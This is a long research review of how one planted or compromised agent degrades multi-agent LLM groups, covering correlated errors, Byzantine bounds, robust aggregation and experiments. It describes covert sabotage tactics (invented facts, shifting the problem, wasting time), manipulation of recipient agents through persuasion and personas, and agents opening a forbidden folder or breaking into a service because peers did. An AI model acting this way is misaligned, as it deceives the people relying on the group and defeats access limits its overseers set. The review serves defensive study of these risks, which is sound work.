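A group of independent voters with the same accuracy would be right 94.2% of the time. Adding more agents barely helps, because the group "cannot beat the facts", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. Even an infinitely large group would be right only on the clear briefs, 87.5% of the time.

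A planted vote reduces this group's accuracy from 86.9% to 83.0%, a smaller drop than among independent voters. On clear briefs, the other four agents are each right 90% of the time and usually outvote it. On misleading briefs, the group would nearly always have been wrong anyway.

Shared errors also make a unanimous vote less reliable. Five independent voters with 80% accuracy would all be wrong in 0.03% of decisions, and a unanimous vote would be right 99.9% of the time. In the example with misleading briefs, all five are wrong in 7.4% of decisions, and a unanimous vote is right only 87.5% of the time. Disagreement is poor evidence of an attack, because at least one of five independent benign voters with 80% accuracy dissents in 67% of decisions. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that 20 independent advisers,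 each 90% accurate, would split with at least two on each side about 61% of the time.

A simple formula estimates how many independent votes a group is worth. Let ρ be the average correlation between two agents' errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among N agents as

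p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

With n independent agents the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured ρ for nine language models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items. Its best member was right on 71.8%, and a simulated panel with independent errors was right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such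 item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Kohli deliberately included items that the human annotators disagreed on, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible minority readings. But the effective number stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 on three other datasets, including one where the panel was 93% accurate.

Errors are often highly correlated even between models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. This agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. A firm that builds its group from the best available models may therefore get less independence than it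 expects. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula above, those three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

Voting can then be worse than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Voting can still produce a small gain, even when every vote comes from the same model. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) classified speakers at council meetings using three versions of one model, each given different examples and context. The versions were 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% accurate, and their majority vote was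 87.7% accurate. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been 94.3% accurate.

An attacker can also exploit shared errors by arguing for a wrong answer the other agents already lean toward. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model adopts a source's errors more often when they match its own, so a source that shares the model's errors does more harm than one that errs equally often at random. Discussion also reduces the agents' independence. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the variance between agents' scores fell by about half or more over five rounds in most settings.

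### Traitors who tell different members different things

Without one honest counter to collect every vote, members have to learn each other's votes by passing messages, and a hostile member can tell different members different things. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed that one such member can prevent agreement in any group of three that relies on unsigned messages. Engineers had generally assumed that three computers could tolerate a fault in one of them.

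*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals surrounding a city, some of whom are traitors. A commander orders the lieutenants to attack or retreat, and the lieutenants tell each other what they heard. All loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order.

Lecture notes from Imperial College London show why this fails with two lieutenants. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 reports hearing "retreat". Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, because it receives the same messages in both cases. It has to attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 that heard "retreat" has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other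 retreat.

Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant now has three reports of the order, one from the commander and two from the other lieutenants, and follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports, which form a majority. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they end up with the same three reports and make the same choice. In general, a group needs at least 3m + 1 members to tolerate m traitors, so more than two thirds must be loyal. A group of four or five can tolerate one traitor, and a group of seven can tolerate two. Tolerating m traitors also takes at least m + 1 rounds of messages in the worst case.

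Unforgeable signatures lower the number of members required, because Lieutenant 2 can then prove what the commander told it. Pease and colleagues give the minimum with signatures as 2m + 1 members for m traitors, or three members for one traitor. Lamport and colleagues state that with signatures the generals' problem is solvable for any number of traitors. The two results differ because taking a majority of all the members' own answers requires a loyal majority, while relaying one commander's order consistently does not.

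These bounds matter less for many groups of AI agents than their fame suggests, because ordinary software usually delivers the same text to every agent, so a planted agent can't tell different agents different things. Berdoz and colleagues prevented such conflicting messages in their number game, but adding one bad agent to eight benign ones still sharply reduced the success rate. This result is consistent with the theorems, which guarantee agreement only if the loyal members follow a suitable algorithm exactly, because these agents used their own judgment instead.

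### Agreement is not truth

Computer scientists say a group decision should have three properties. Agreement means that all honest members decide the same thing. Termination means that they all eventually decide. Validity requires the decision to depend on what honest members started with, but its exact definition varies. Pease and colleagues require that the value others infer for an honest member be the one it holds. Berdoz and colleagues require that the final number be one that a benign agent proposed at the start.

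In Berdoz and colleagues' experiments, most runs with bad agents reached the 50-round limit without a decision, and few ended on an invalid one. But the bad agents aimed only to prevent agreement, and no agent had a reason to prefer one number over another, so the results give little indication of how often a planted agent could persuade a group to adopt its chosen answer.

A protocol can satisfy all three conditions and still choose the wrong supplier. If a slanted brief leads every benign agent to start with B, the usual form of validity requires the group to choose B. The same happens if a planted agent persuades the benign agents before the protocol begins, because the protocol treats their changed answers as honest ones. Signatures don't prevent this, since they prove who wrote an argument but not that it is correct.

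### Medians, free text and who reads whom

When the answers are numbers, the aggregation rule can limit how far one agent moves the result. Suppose four benign agents estimate a delivery cost at 98, 100, 101 and 102, and a planted agent says 1,000. The mean is 1,401/5 = 280.2, while the median, the middle value after sorting, is 101. If the planted agent said 1,000,000 instead, the mean would rise above 200,000 and the median would still be 101. As long as the four benign estimates don't change, the median stays between 100 and 101 whatever the planted agent says.

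Statisticians measure this resistance with the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad values that can move the result arbitrarily far. The mean of five numbers has a breakdown point of one in five, which shrinks towards zero as the group grows. The median has a breakdown point of about one half, so with five agents it can tolerate two bad values but not three. As long as fewer than half the values are bad, the median stays within the range of the benign estimates. However, the median can't correct an error that the benign agents share, and it offers no protection if they read the planted estimate first and adjust their own.

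Written answers have no obvious median because they have no natural order. A firm must decide what to measure before it can sort five supplier reports and take the middle one. It can reduce each report to a vote for "A" or "B", but this discards the reasons. It can also score each report, but then the result depends on who does the scoring.

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), each agent rates its own answer and its neighbours' answers from 0 to 1 for correctness. It discards up to F of the lowest-rated answers that score below its own, where F is the maximum number of bad neighbours it expects, and revises its answer using the rest. Lee and colleagues prove that, if no reliable agent has more than F bad neighbours and the network is well enough connected, every answer a reliable agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer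 from any reliable agent. The proof does not guarantee that these answers are correct, so a planted agent can pass the filter every time if the scoring model rates its wrong answer highly.

Discarding messages can also cut agents off from each other, so the network needs spare connections. Lee and colleagues use a condition called r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-empty sets of agents with no members in common, at least one set contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that set. If agents filter out F neighbours, r must be at least F + 1 to ensure that some agent's information can still reach all the others.

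For one bad neighbour, r must therefore be at least 2. A fully connected group of five meets this requirement, with r = 3. A star doesn't, however many agents it has. Its r is only 1, because the two sets can each be a single outer agent whose only neighbour is the hub. If an outer agent discards the hub's message, it has no other message to read, and if it keeps the message, it has no second source to compare it with.

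## Experiments that plant one bad agent in a group

How much one bad agent will harm a firm's group of agents depends on how persuasive that agent is and how readily the others give in. Researchers therefore can't derive the harm from a theorem and have to measure it by experiment.

In 2024, most experiments of this kind tracked the spread of bad content. Ju and colleagues planted an agent that spread false and toxic claims through a simulated chat community, and *NetSafe*, by Yu and colleagues, varied the number and arrangement of faulty agents. In a study first circulated that year, Huang and colleagues argued that this work had neglected ordinary tasks such as writing code or translating. Later experiments mostly score the group's finished work, and some use planted agents that are much harder to notice.

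### How much accuracy one agent can cost

In a mixture of agents, several models answer a question, several more read those answers and write improved ones, and a final model composes the reply. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested a mixture of seven agents, with three in each of the first two layers and one in the last. One test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another model judges whether replies to 805 open-ended questions beat those from an older version of GPT-4. After a correction for reply length, Llama 3.1 70B won 38.1% of these comparisons alone and 49.2% as the final model of the mixture. When Wolf and colleagues told one second-layer agent to argue against the answers it read and allowed it to invent evidence, the mixture's win rate fell to 37.9%, slightly below Llama's rate alone.

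That agent was Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the mixture. With the smaller Mixtral 8x22B in the same position, the mixture lost 4.5 points instead of 11.3 and kept a little over half of its advantage.

One agent can do more harm if it holds information that the others lack. Wolf and colleagues also used 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. The final model never saw the passage and relied on the other six agents. The benign agents received the correct answer and had to argue for it without stating it, which explains why the groups scored so well without a planted agent. The planted agent received a wrong answer, argued for it and attacked the right one. The planted agent cut accuracy from 97.4% to 87.8% when all six agents read the whole passage, and from 92.8% to 44.3% when each read a different excerpt. By itself and without the passage, the final model scored 37.9%.

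The two results are not directly comparable, because the final model was Llama 3.1 70B in one and Mixtral in the other, and the planted agent ignored its peers' messages only in the version with excerpts. But the version with excerpts did more damage with Llama too. In that version, removing the planted agent's message raised accuracy by 25.5 points with Llama and 45 points with Mixtral, even though the group also lost that agent's excerpt. The group would have done much better with the excerpt missing than with a false account of it. A firm takes the same kind of risk if only one agent in its supplier pipeline can read the delivery records.

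Debating groups also lose accuracy. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024) found that an adversary in a debate lowered other members' accuracy by up to 30%. In *When collaboration fails* (2026), Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues report that one agent arguing coherently and confidently for wrong answers lowered overall accuracy by 10–40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. They also report that two common ways of improving a model's answers can strengthen the attack: generating several drafts and keeping the best, and retrieving documents to support an argument. Both made flawed arguments look more credible, even when the retrieved material was poor.

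In Huang and colleagues' tests, groups of agents scored slightly higher than a single agent, but adding one faulty member made them score lower. With GPT-3.5, groups with a faulty member averaged about 43.5 out of 100 across four kinds of task, while a single healthy agent scored 48.0. A single agent with the same faults scored 21.7 or 31.7, depending on how the researchers introduced them. Working in a group therefore limited much of the damage, but using one reliable agent alone was still better than adding it to a group with a faulty member.

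### Obvious errors and hidden ones

Groups handle obvious mistakes better than plausible ones. In Huang and colleagues' coding tests, six groups of two to five GPT-3.5 agents averaged 64.7% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Syntax errors lowered this to 47.8%, and mistakes that left the code valid but wrong lowered it to 39.2%. One system, Self-collaboration, runs its code through a compiler, which rejects invalid code. Syntax errors lowered that system's score by less than one point, while mistakes in valid code lowered it by 35.

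A planted agent can also do harm without writing anything that looks like an error. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, designed four covert agents that appear cooperative. One argues for a defensible but inferior answer, another gradually moves the discussion to a slightly different problem, a third presents invented facts as common knowledge, and the fourth wastes time on needless checks. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and each group attempted 100 questions from each of six tests covering general knowledge, mathematics, biographies and coding.

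Among agents discussing as equals, the agent with invented facts did the most harm on average. It lowered accuracy on biographies from 70% to 45% and on HumanEval from 84% to 55%. The agent that changed the problem lowered HumanEval accuracy to 51%, because the group then wrote code for the wrong task. The agent that wasted time barely affected accuracy on most tests, but it increased the text processed per general-knowledge question by 68%. An owner who checks only the final answers would not notice this increase.

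Xie and colleagues also built a detector that infers a personality profile from each agent's messages, then questions any agent whose behaviour drifts. In groups of equals, it caught 74% of the agents arguing for inferior answers but only 56% of the time-wasters, and roughly a fifth of the agents it flagged were innocent. It caught as many as 95% of the agents that made no effort to hide what they were doing. Tests that use only obvious sabotage may therefore greatly overstate how well a defence works.

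An attacker may not need to control an agent. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who knows which model one member of a group runs on and nothing about the others. The attacker adds misleading text to the group's task, tuned against a simulated opponent so that the known member will keep defending the wrong answer when a peer disagrees. Liu and colleagues tested this mainly on pairs of small open models that had to judge whether a request was harmful. The pairs almost never agreed on the wrong verdict without the added text. With it, they did so in fewer than a tenth of cases when the known member was paired with one model, and in nearly all cases when it was paired with another. Screening agents before they join would not stop this attack, because the known member is benign.

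### Whether a hub protects the group

Studies disagree about which arrangement best withstands a bad agent. Huang and colleagues tested two systems of each type: linear systems, which are pipelines; flat systems, in which agents only exchange messages as equals; and hierarchical systems, in which a judge or similar agent is above the others. The table gives their average scores out of 100 across GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, followed by the points lost in a smaller check with Llama 3.1 70B.

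| Arrangement | No faulty agent | One faulty agent | Loss | Llama loss, rewritten profile | Llama loss, corrupted messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 61.4 | 37.7 | 23.7 | 61.9 | 35.1 |
| Flat | 60.9 | 50.4 | 10.5 | 37.8 | 40.2 |
| Hierarchical | 60.4 | 54.9 | 5.5 | 9.2 | 20.5 |

The hierarchical systems lost least in every comparison. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the top agent always seeing several versions of the answer from agents doing the same job. In the linear coding systems, the last agent tests a single version written by the faulty coder. The advantage may therefore come from having two agents attempt the same work, which a firm could arrange without a hierarchy. The comparison also rests on few systems. Only one linear and one flat system attempted all four kinds of task, so a weakness in either system's software would look like a weakness of its arrangement.

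Xie and colleagues compared groups of peers with equal authority, groups with a coordinator that hands out the work, and layered groups with planners above and checkers below. The table shows accuracy without and with a planted agent. Results for individual tests use the most harmful covert agent, and the average uses the three that target accuracy.

| Arrangement | HumanEval (coding) | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | Average of six tests |
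|---|---|---|---|
| Peers | 84% → 51% | 58% → 46% | 75.8% → 62.8% |
| Coordinator | 72% → 56% | 57% → 43% | 70.7% → 62.2% |
| Layered | 76% → 62% | 66% → 50% | 75.8% → 65.1% |

The groups with a coordinator lost the least accuracy on average, but they were also the least accurate without an attack. With a planted agent present, they did no better than groups of peers. Accuracy under attack is the more useful comparison for an owner who expects attacks, and the layered groups were slightly ahead on that measure. The margins are small given that each score on a single test has a standard error of up to about five points.

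The type of task explains part of the disagreement. Peer groups lost 33 points on coding, about twice as much as the other two arrangements, but slightly less than the others on multiple choice. In open-ended work, a planted agent can redirect the whole discussion, and a coordinator that defines the task at the start limits this. In multiple choice, there is little room to change the task, and the planted agent only has to make one wrong option look attractive to whoever decides. But this explanation does not fit every result. On school mathematics problems, layered groups lost 25 points to the agent that changed the problem, while peer groups lost only 7.

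The bad agent's position also matters. Huang and colleagues made only worker agents faulty in their main experiments, but in a smaller test they made the agents that assign the work faulty instead. MetaGPT's coding score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. Camel, a two-agent system, scored 25.3 when the agent assigning the work was faulty and 29.3 when the worker was. Each gap amounts to seven or eight programming problems. Both faulty-worker scores match those the paper lists for a different way of introducing errors, so the comparison may mix two methods.

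Huang and colleagues' direct test of a star network, with one leader and three workers, agrees with their main results but provides very little evidence. Four GPT-3.5 agents attempted 50 trick arithmetic questions. Adding a faulty agent reduced the number of correct answers by three or four in the star, and by four to six when all the agents read one another's output. Huang and colleagues credit the single leader with containing the errors, which assumes that the leader is not the faulty agent. Abedini and colleagues deliberately put their planted agent at the hub and found that it did far more harm there than in an outer position. Xie and colleagues chose the position at random, so their results for groups with a coordinator average over runs where the coordinator was hostile and runs where it was not.

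*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests groups of four agents with tools, in fields such as law, finance and healthcare, using ten different language models. In one attack, one agent's instructions are altered so that it gives erroneous or contradictory output. In the AutoGen software, this attack succeeded in 44% of runs with an orchestrator and 47% under each of two arrangements without one, so the orchestrator gave little protection against a bad member. It helped more against malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent retrieved, which succeeded in 27% of runs, compared with 56% when agents took fixed turns. Kavathekar and colleagues also call the orchestrator a single point of failure, but they infer this from the design, and their main results include no test of a compromised orchestrator. Abedini and colleagues' hub experiments are better evidence for the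 claim.

In Wolf and colleagues' reading test, the deceptive agents closest to the final model did not always do the most harm, which counts against the simple explanation that the agent with the last word decides the outcome. With Llama 3.1 70B as the final model, three deceptive agents in the first layer cut accuracy to 23.2%, while three in the second layer, directly before the final model, cut it only to 64.2%. The deceptive agents in the second layer had read truthful answers from the first, which made their own arguments less misleading. When Wolf and colleagues stopped them from reading those answers, the second layer became the more harmful position. Deceptive agents in the first layer also have more agents to mislead. They caused the larger drop even though the benign agents in the second layer had the passage and the correct answer in their prompts.

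Huang and colleagues' linear systems are also evidence against the idea that a healthy agent speaking last protects the group, because a healthy tester spoke last in both and they still lost the most performance. Speaking order does affect debates, though. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on reasoning tasks changed significantly depending on which view the agent in each speaking position argued for.

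These results suggest that a hub protects a group if it is sound and receives several attempts at the same work to compare. A hostile hub is worse than no hub. Dense connections have mixed effects because they expose every agent to the planted argument but also to more correct answers to weigh against it.

### Adding agents and rounds

The averaging equations predict that more benign agents will dilute the influence of a planted one, and Abedini and colleagues generally found this when they went from four agents to eight. Xie and colleagues found the opposite in a group of peers where one agent tried to change the problem. With two rounds of discussion, the group's coding accuracy fell from 56% with three agents to 31% with six. Accuracy also fell as the number of rounds rose from one to four.

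The two planted agents work differently, which may explain the contradiction. Abedini and colleagues' agent defends a wrong answer against peers that have already given their own, so each extra peer can add a correct answer. Xie and colleagues' agent changes the question. A peer that starts working on the new question repeats the change to everyone else, so a larger group can repeat it more often. But larger groups may also do worse for reasons unrelated to a planted agent, as they did in Berdoz and colleagues' number game. Xie and colleagues don't describe runs without a planted agent at each group size, so the covert agent may not have caused the whole decline.

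Kraidia and colleagues conclude that extra agents or rounds do not reliably help, and *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* also found that they had little effect. When Huang and colleagues injected errors into Camel, its two agents talked for an average of 8.9 rounds on programs that worked and 11.6 on programs that didn't. The longer discussions didn't necessarily cause the failures, since harder problems probably take longer and fail more often, but the figures show that agents can discuss a fault at length without fixing it.

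### Reviewers, filters and removal

Huang and colleagues tested two defences based on review. The Challenger adds an instruction to every agent's profile that it should question the work it receives. The Inspector is an additional agent that intercepts every message, checks it and corrects it. These are the coding scores for Self-collaboration, a chain of three agents:

| | No defence | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
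|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Faulty agent, rewritten profile | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Faulty agent, corrupted messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The often-quoted recovery of 96.4% comes from the middle row. The faulty agent lowered the system's performance by 32.9 points, and the two defences together restored 31.7 of them. The 96.4% therefore applies to only one system, one kind of task and one way of making an agent faulty. For corrupted messages, the recovery was 93%.

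Even so, the Challenger result is encouraging, because changing the agents' instructions recovered most of the lost performance without adding another agent. The healthy agents could apparently already recognise the errors but had no instruction to object. This defence suits coding because an agent can check a program against its specification, but an agent that questions a claim about a supplier's delivery record may have nothing to check it against. Kraidia and colleagues found that simple prompt-based defences did not reliably stop a persuasive debater. The Inspector has a different weakness: every message passes through it, so if an attacker took it over, it would have more control than any hub in these experiments.

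Wolf and colleagues tried filtering instead of review. Their software converts the three second-layer answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, sorts them into two clusters and discards the smaller one. In the reading test with excerpts, this raised accuracy from 44% to 82%. On AlpacaEval, it raised the win rate from 37.9% to 50.2%, slightly above the rate with no planted agent. The filter works without access to the right answer, but only if the bad agent is the one that disagrees. If two of the three agents made the same error, the filter would remove the only correct answer.

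Removing a suspected agent has mixed results. It raised accuracy by about 10 points in several of Xie and colleagues' settings, but on HumanEval it reduced accuracy in all three arrangements, apparently because the covert agent was still contributing useful work and the groups were too small to do without it. Reminding the suspected agent of its role and task, instead of removing it, raised HumanEval accuracy by 2 to 4 points.

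### Small groups, answer keys and older models

Most of these groups have two to seven agents, so one planted agent is a large share of the group. The percentages can't be applied to a group of a hundred, where one agent may have less influence or may start a cascade too large to occur in a small group.

Nearly all the tests also have an answer key. A choice of supplier often has none, so a planted agent could shift the decision without anyone being able to count it as an error. Huang and colleagues came closest to open-ended work when they asked for the computer game Snake. A single GPT-3.5 agent produced a game with a snake that no one could steer, while Camel's two agents produced a playable one. After the researchers made one of the two agents faulty, the game still started and would have passed a quick check that it runs, but the snake moved too fast and the left arrow could send it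 upwards.

Small changes in the set-up can also alter the results. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, a team leader discusses a technical problem with an adviser that pushes a wrong answer, and the leader's standard instructions include a warning about misleading advice. The wording of the instructions, the task, and the number, order and even names of the agents strongly affected the outcome. Huang and colleagues gave their healthy agents no warning. Such choices may explain part of the difference between any two studies.

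Most of the models tested are also old. Huang and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and Wolf and colleagues on models from 2024. Newer models may be harder to mislead, but they also make better attackers. When Huang and colleagues rewrote an agent's profile to make it faulty, scores fell by an average of 11.4 points in GPT-3.5 groups and 18.2 in GPT-4o groups, because the stronger model was better at following the instruction to insert errors that others would overlook. Wolf and colleagues found that a larger final model resisted deception better in the reading test, where one planted agent lowered its score by 26 points at 8 billion parameters and 7 points at 405 billion. On AlpacaEval, the loss was about the same at every size. Abedini and colleagues' planted agents still persuaded groups built on two newer models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini.

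## Experiments on when an agent adopts a peer's view

A planted agent does most of its damage through the agents that adopt its view, so some researchers study one recipient at a time. They keep the recipient and its task fixed, change one feature of the messages it reads, and count how often it abandons an answer or rule it would otherwise have kept.

### How many peers disagree

Ko and colleagues ran the most systematic of these experiments, using a judge that reads five peers' opinions and then decides alone. They tested six models as the judge: Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Gemma 3 12B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the main test, the peers ran on the same model as the judge. The adversarial peers all argued for the same wrong option, usually in one sentence.

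The questions came from three tests. Each question in BBQ, a test for social bias, follows a short story about two people and has three options. The right choice is "unknown" in the ambiguous version, where the story doesn't contain the answer, but not in the clear version, where it does. MMLU-Pro consists of hard exam questions, here with ten options each, and MetaTool's questions are about whether a request needs a software tool and, if so, which one. The table shows Ko and colleagues' accuracy figures for four sets of questions, averaged over the six judges.

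| Adversaries among the five peers | BBQ gender, ambiguous | BBQ gender, clear | MMLU-Pro, science and maths | MMLU-Pro, social science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, no peers | 96.7% | 89.6% | 42.2% | 64.2% |
| 0 | 97.5% | 90.0% | 44.9% | 65.2% |
| 1 | 97.1% | 88.3% | 44.1% | 65.3% |
| 2 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 41.1% | 62.8% |
| 3 | 77.4% | 64.4% | 30.0% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 42.8% | 46.8% | 19.8% | 40.0% |
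| 5 | 16.2% | 31.1% | 12.2% | 26.3% |

One adversary among five peers lowered the average judge's accuracy by less than two points on any of these sets, while adding a third lowered it by a further 10 to 19 points. The effect varied by model. On the clear gender questions, a single adversary lowered the smaller Qwen model's accuracy by 5 points and GPT-4o's by half a point. When all five peers were adversarial, Gemma correctly answered at most 8% of any kind of BBQ question, and Claude 3.5 Haiku 42–57%.

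The judges did more than count votes. They were right on 77% of the ambiguous gender questions and 64% of the clear ones, whereas a vote count would have chosen the adversaries' answer whenever three of them agreed. They might have done better with different instructions. Their prompt asked them to choose an answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and not to explain it, which encouraged deference and prevented written reasoning.

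Ko and colleagues also tested o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, as the judge, with GPT-4o as the adversaries. They stress that it remained susceptible. On ambiguous questions about race, five adversaries cut its accuracy from 99% to 28%, close to GPT-4o's 24%. Reasoning seems to have helped on the clear questions about race, where the story contained the answer, because o4-mini's accuracy fell only to 72%, compared with 52% for GPT-4o.

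### Capability, length and tone

To test whether abler peers are more persuasive, Ko and colleagues changed the model behind the adversaries. The judge never learned which model had written an opinion, so any effect had to come from the text. These are the scores of the smaller Qwen judge:

| Adversaries | BBQ | MMLU-Pro | Is a tool needed? | Which tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Qwen 7B | 88.9% | 38.8% | 57.8% | 73.8% |
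| One Qwen 14B | 87.2% | 37.6% | 56.4% | 67.6% |
| One GPT-4o | 84.4% | 37.6% | 50.7% | 70.1% |
| Three Qwen 7B | 75.0% | 29.9% | 46.4% | 69.5% |
| Three Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 22.6% | 28.0% | 61.4% |
| Three GPT-4o | 67.0% | 25.2% | 32.8% | 65.6% |

More capable adversaries harmed this judge more in every column. The larger Qwen judge was harder to sway. With one adversary, its BBQ score stayed between 91% and 93% regardless of which of six models wrote the adversary's opinion.

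Ko and colleagues also conclude that a judge is easier to persuade when the adversaries come from its own model family. With three adversaries, Qwen 14B harmed the Qwen judges more than GPT-4o did in five of eight comparisons and less in two. With one adversary, it did more harm in only one of the eight. If the family effect is real, it therefore matters more with several adversaries than with one.

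Length had a clearer effect for a single adversary. The next table gives the larger Qwen judge's accuracy on clear BBQ questions and the average number of words the adversary wrote on the gender questions. The numbers for race are almost the same.

| Adversary's argument | Words | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 53 | 81.4% | 91.4% |
| Three sentences | 76 | 79.8% | 89.1% |
| One paragraph | 111 | 77.2% | 86.0% |
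| Five sentences | 117 | 77.5% | 86.5% |
| Three paragraphs | 254 | 71.9% | 81.2% |

In Ko and colleagues' experiment, lengthening one adversary's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs lowered the judge's score by about 10 points. Replacing a benign peer with a second one-sentence adversary lowered it by 16 points on gender and 18 on race. The extra length was therefore a little over half as disruptive as a second adversary, although they write that one long-winded adversary can be as disruptive as a larger number of adversaries. Longer arguments also contain more claims, so the experiment can't separate the effect of extra words from that of extra (invented) reasons. Testing an adversary that repeats a single reason at length would help to separate them.

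Length made no difference to this judge on the ambiguous questions, and on MMLU-Pro it lowered the judge's score by less than two points. The contrast may come from what the adversary has to argue. When a question is clear, the adversary can sometimes argue that the evidence is inconclusive, and a long argument can make that sound careful. But "unknown" is the right answer to an ambiguous question, so there the adversary has to accuse or credit a particular person without evidence.

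Some of the judges' "errors" on clear questions are also defensible. In one example, a neighbour supports a transgender man because of his recent mental health diagnosis. The question asks who doesn't have such a diagnosis, and the answer key lists the neighbour. After reading four benign opinions and one from a more capable adversary, the judge chose "unknown" because the story gives no information about the neighbour's mental health. This reasoning is sound, though Ko and colleagues present the answer as undue trust in a more capable peer.

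The adversaries' tone mattered least. Ko and colleagues told three adversaries to stress their credibility, their logic or the audience's emotions, and compared them with three that had no such instruction. None of these styles consistently reduced the smaller Qwen judge's accuracy further. Appeals to credibility and logic reduced the larger judge's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, and all three styles reduced it on ambiguous BBQ questions, by up to 7 points, but not on clear ones. The comparison probably understates the effect of claimed authority, because several of the standard prompts already told adversaries to sound authoritative or allowed them to invent sources.

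### Who the peer claims to be

Many developers give agents personas, such as a profession or a nationality, to make their answers more varied. Li, Liu and Feng (2026), in *From Single to Societal*, tested whether an agent's persona alone changes how much other agents believe it. They wrote the opening answers in advance and changed only the persona label, so the same text came from "a woman" in one run and "a man" in another. Agents running on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 discussed 455 graduate-level science questions and 854 debatable claims.

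Li and colleagues define a persona's trustworthiness as how often an agent without a persona gives up its own position for that of the agent with the persona. Insistence is how often the agent with the persona keeps its own position. Between the most and least trusted personas in a set (five genders or four races), trustworthiness differed by 6.7 points on average, and insistence by 4.7. The gaps in trustworthiness ranged from 1.3 points for GPT-4o on gender in the science questions to 12.9 for Gemini on race in the debates. The smallest gaps may be noise, since chance alone would produce a small difference between the highest and lowest of several scores.

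Agents trusted male and White personas less than others, and they yielded more often to agents that shared their own persona. Li and colleagues found the same patterns in groups of up to six agents over several rounds. An attacker who can write a planted agent's profile could therefore gain a few points of influence by giving it the same persona as the target. The effect is smaller than that of a hostile majority, but it is informative because an agent's gender or race label is not evidence about a physics problem.

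Rank may have a similar effect. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes an experiment in which researchers gave models roles such as manager and employee. The lower-ranking agents were easier to persuade and more likely to follow unsafe requests. Worker agents in a group with an orchestrator have a similarly low rank by design.

Agents also influence each other when there is no correct answer. *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulated more than 2,500 debates on five contentious subjects and tracked agents that were told to start from the centre. These agents tended to move towards the larger camp or the more intelligent agents. This agrees with Ko and colleagues' findings on numbers and capability, but without correct answers to compare against, it can't show whether the agents reasoned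 badly. PsyPost reports simulations in which the majority's influence weakened for most models as the group grew, so results from groups of five or ten may overstate that influence in groups of hundreds.

### What peers do

A peer can also influence an agent without arguing, by reporting its own actions. In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Laurmaa describes such a test at the security company Check Point. The test followed the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and one agent justified continuing with the words "peers doing it".

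Check Point's researchers assigned one agent to a finance team and forbade it to open a certain folder. Its report required a file from that folder, so it could obey only by saying it was blocked and asking for help. Before each step, the agent read a shared board with updates from ten teammates. The researchers had scripted every update, so they could run each condition hundreds of times and change only one thing between conditions.

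| What the teammates posted | Runs in which the agent opened the folder |
|---|---|
| *Arguments and single reversal* | |
| Baseline | 33% |
| Insistence that the ban was over and that several of them had read the file | 11% |
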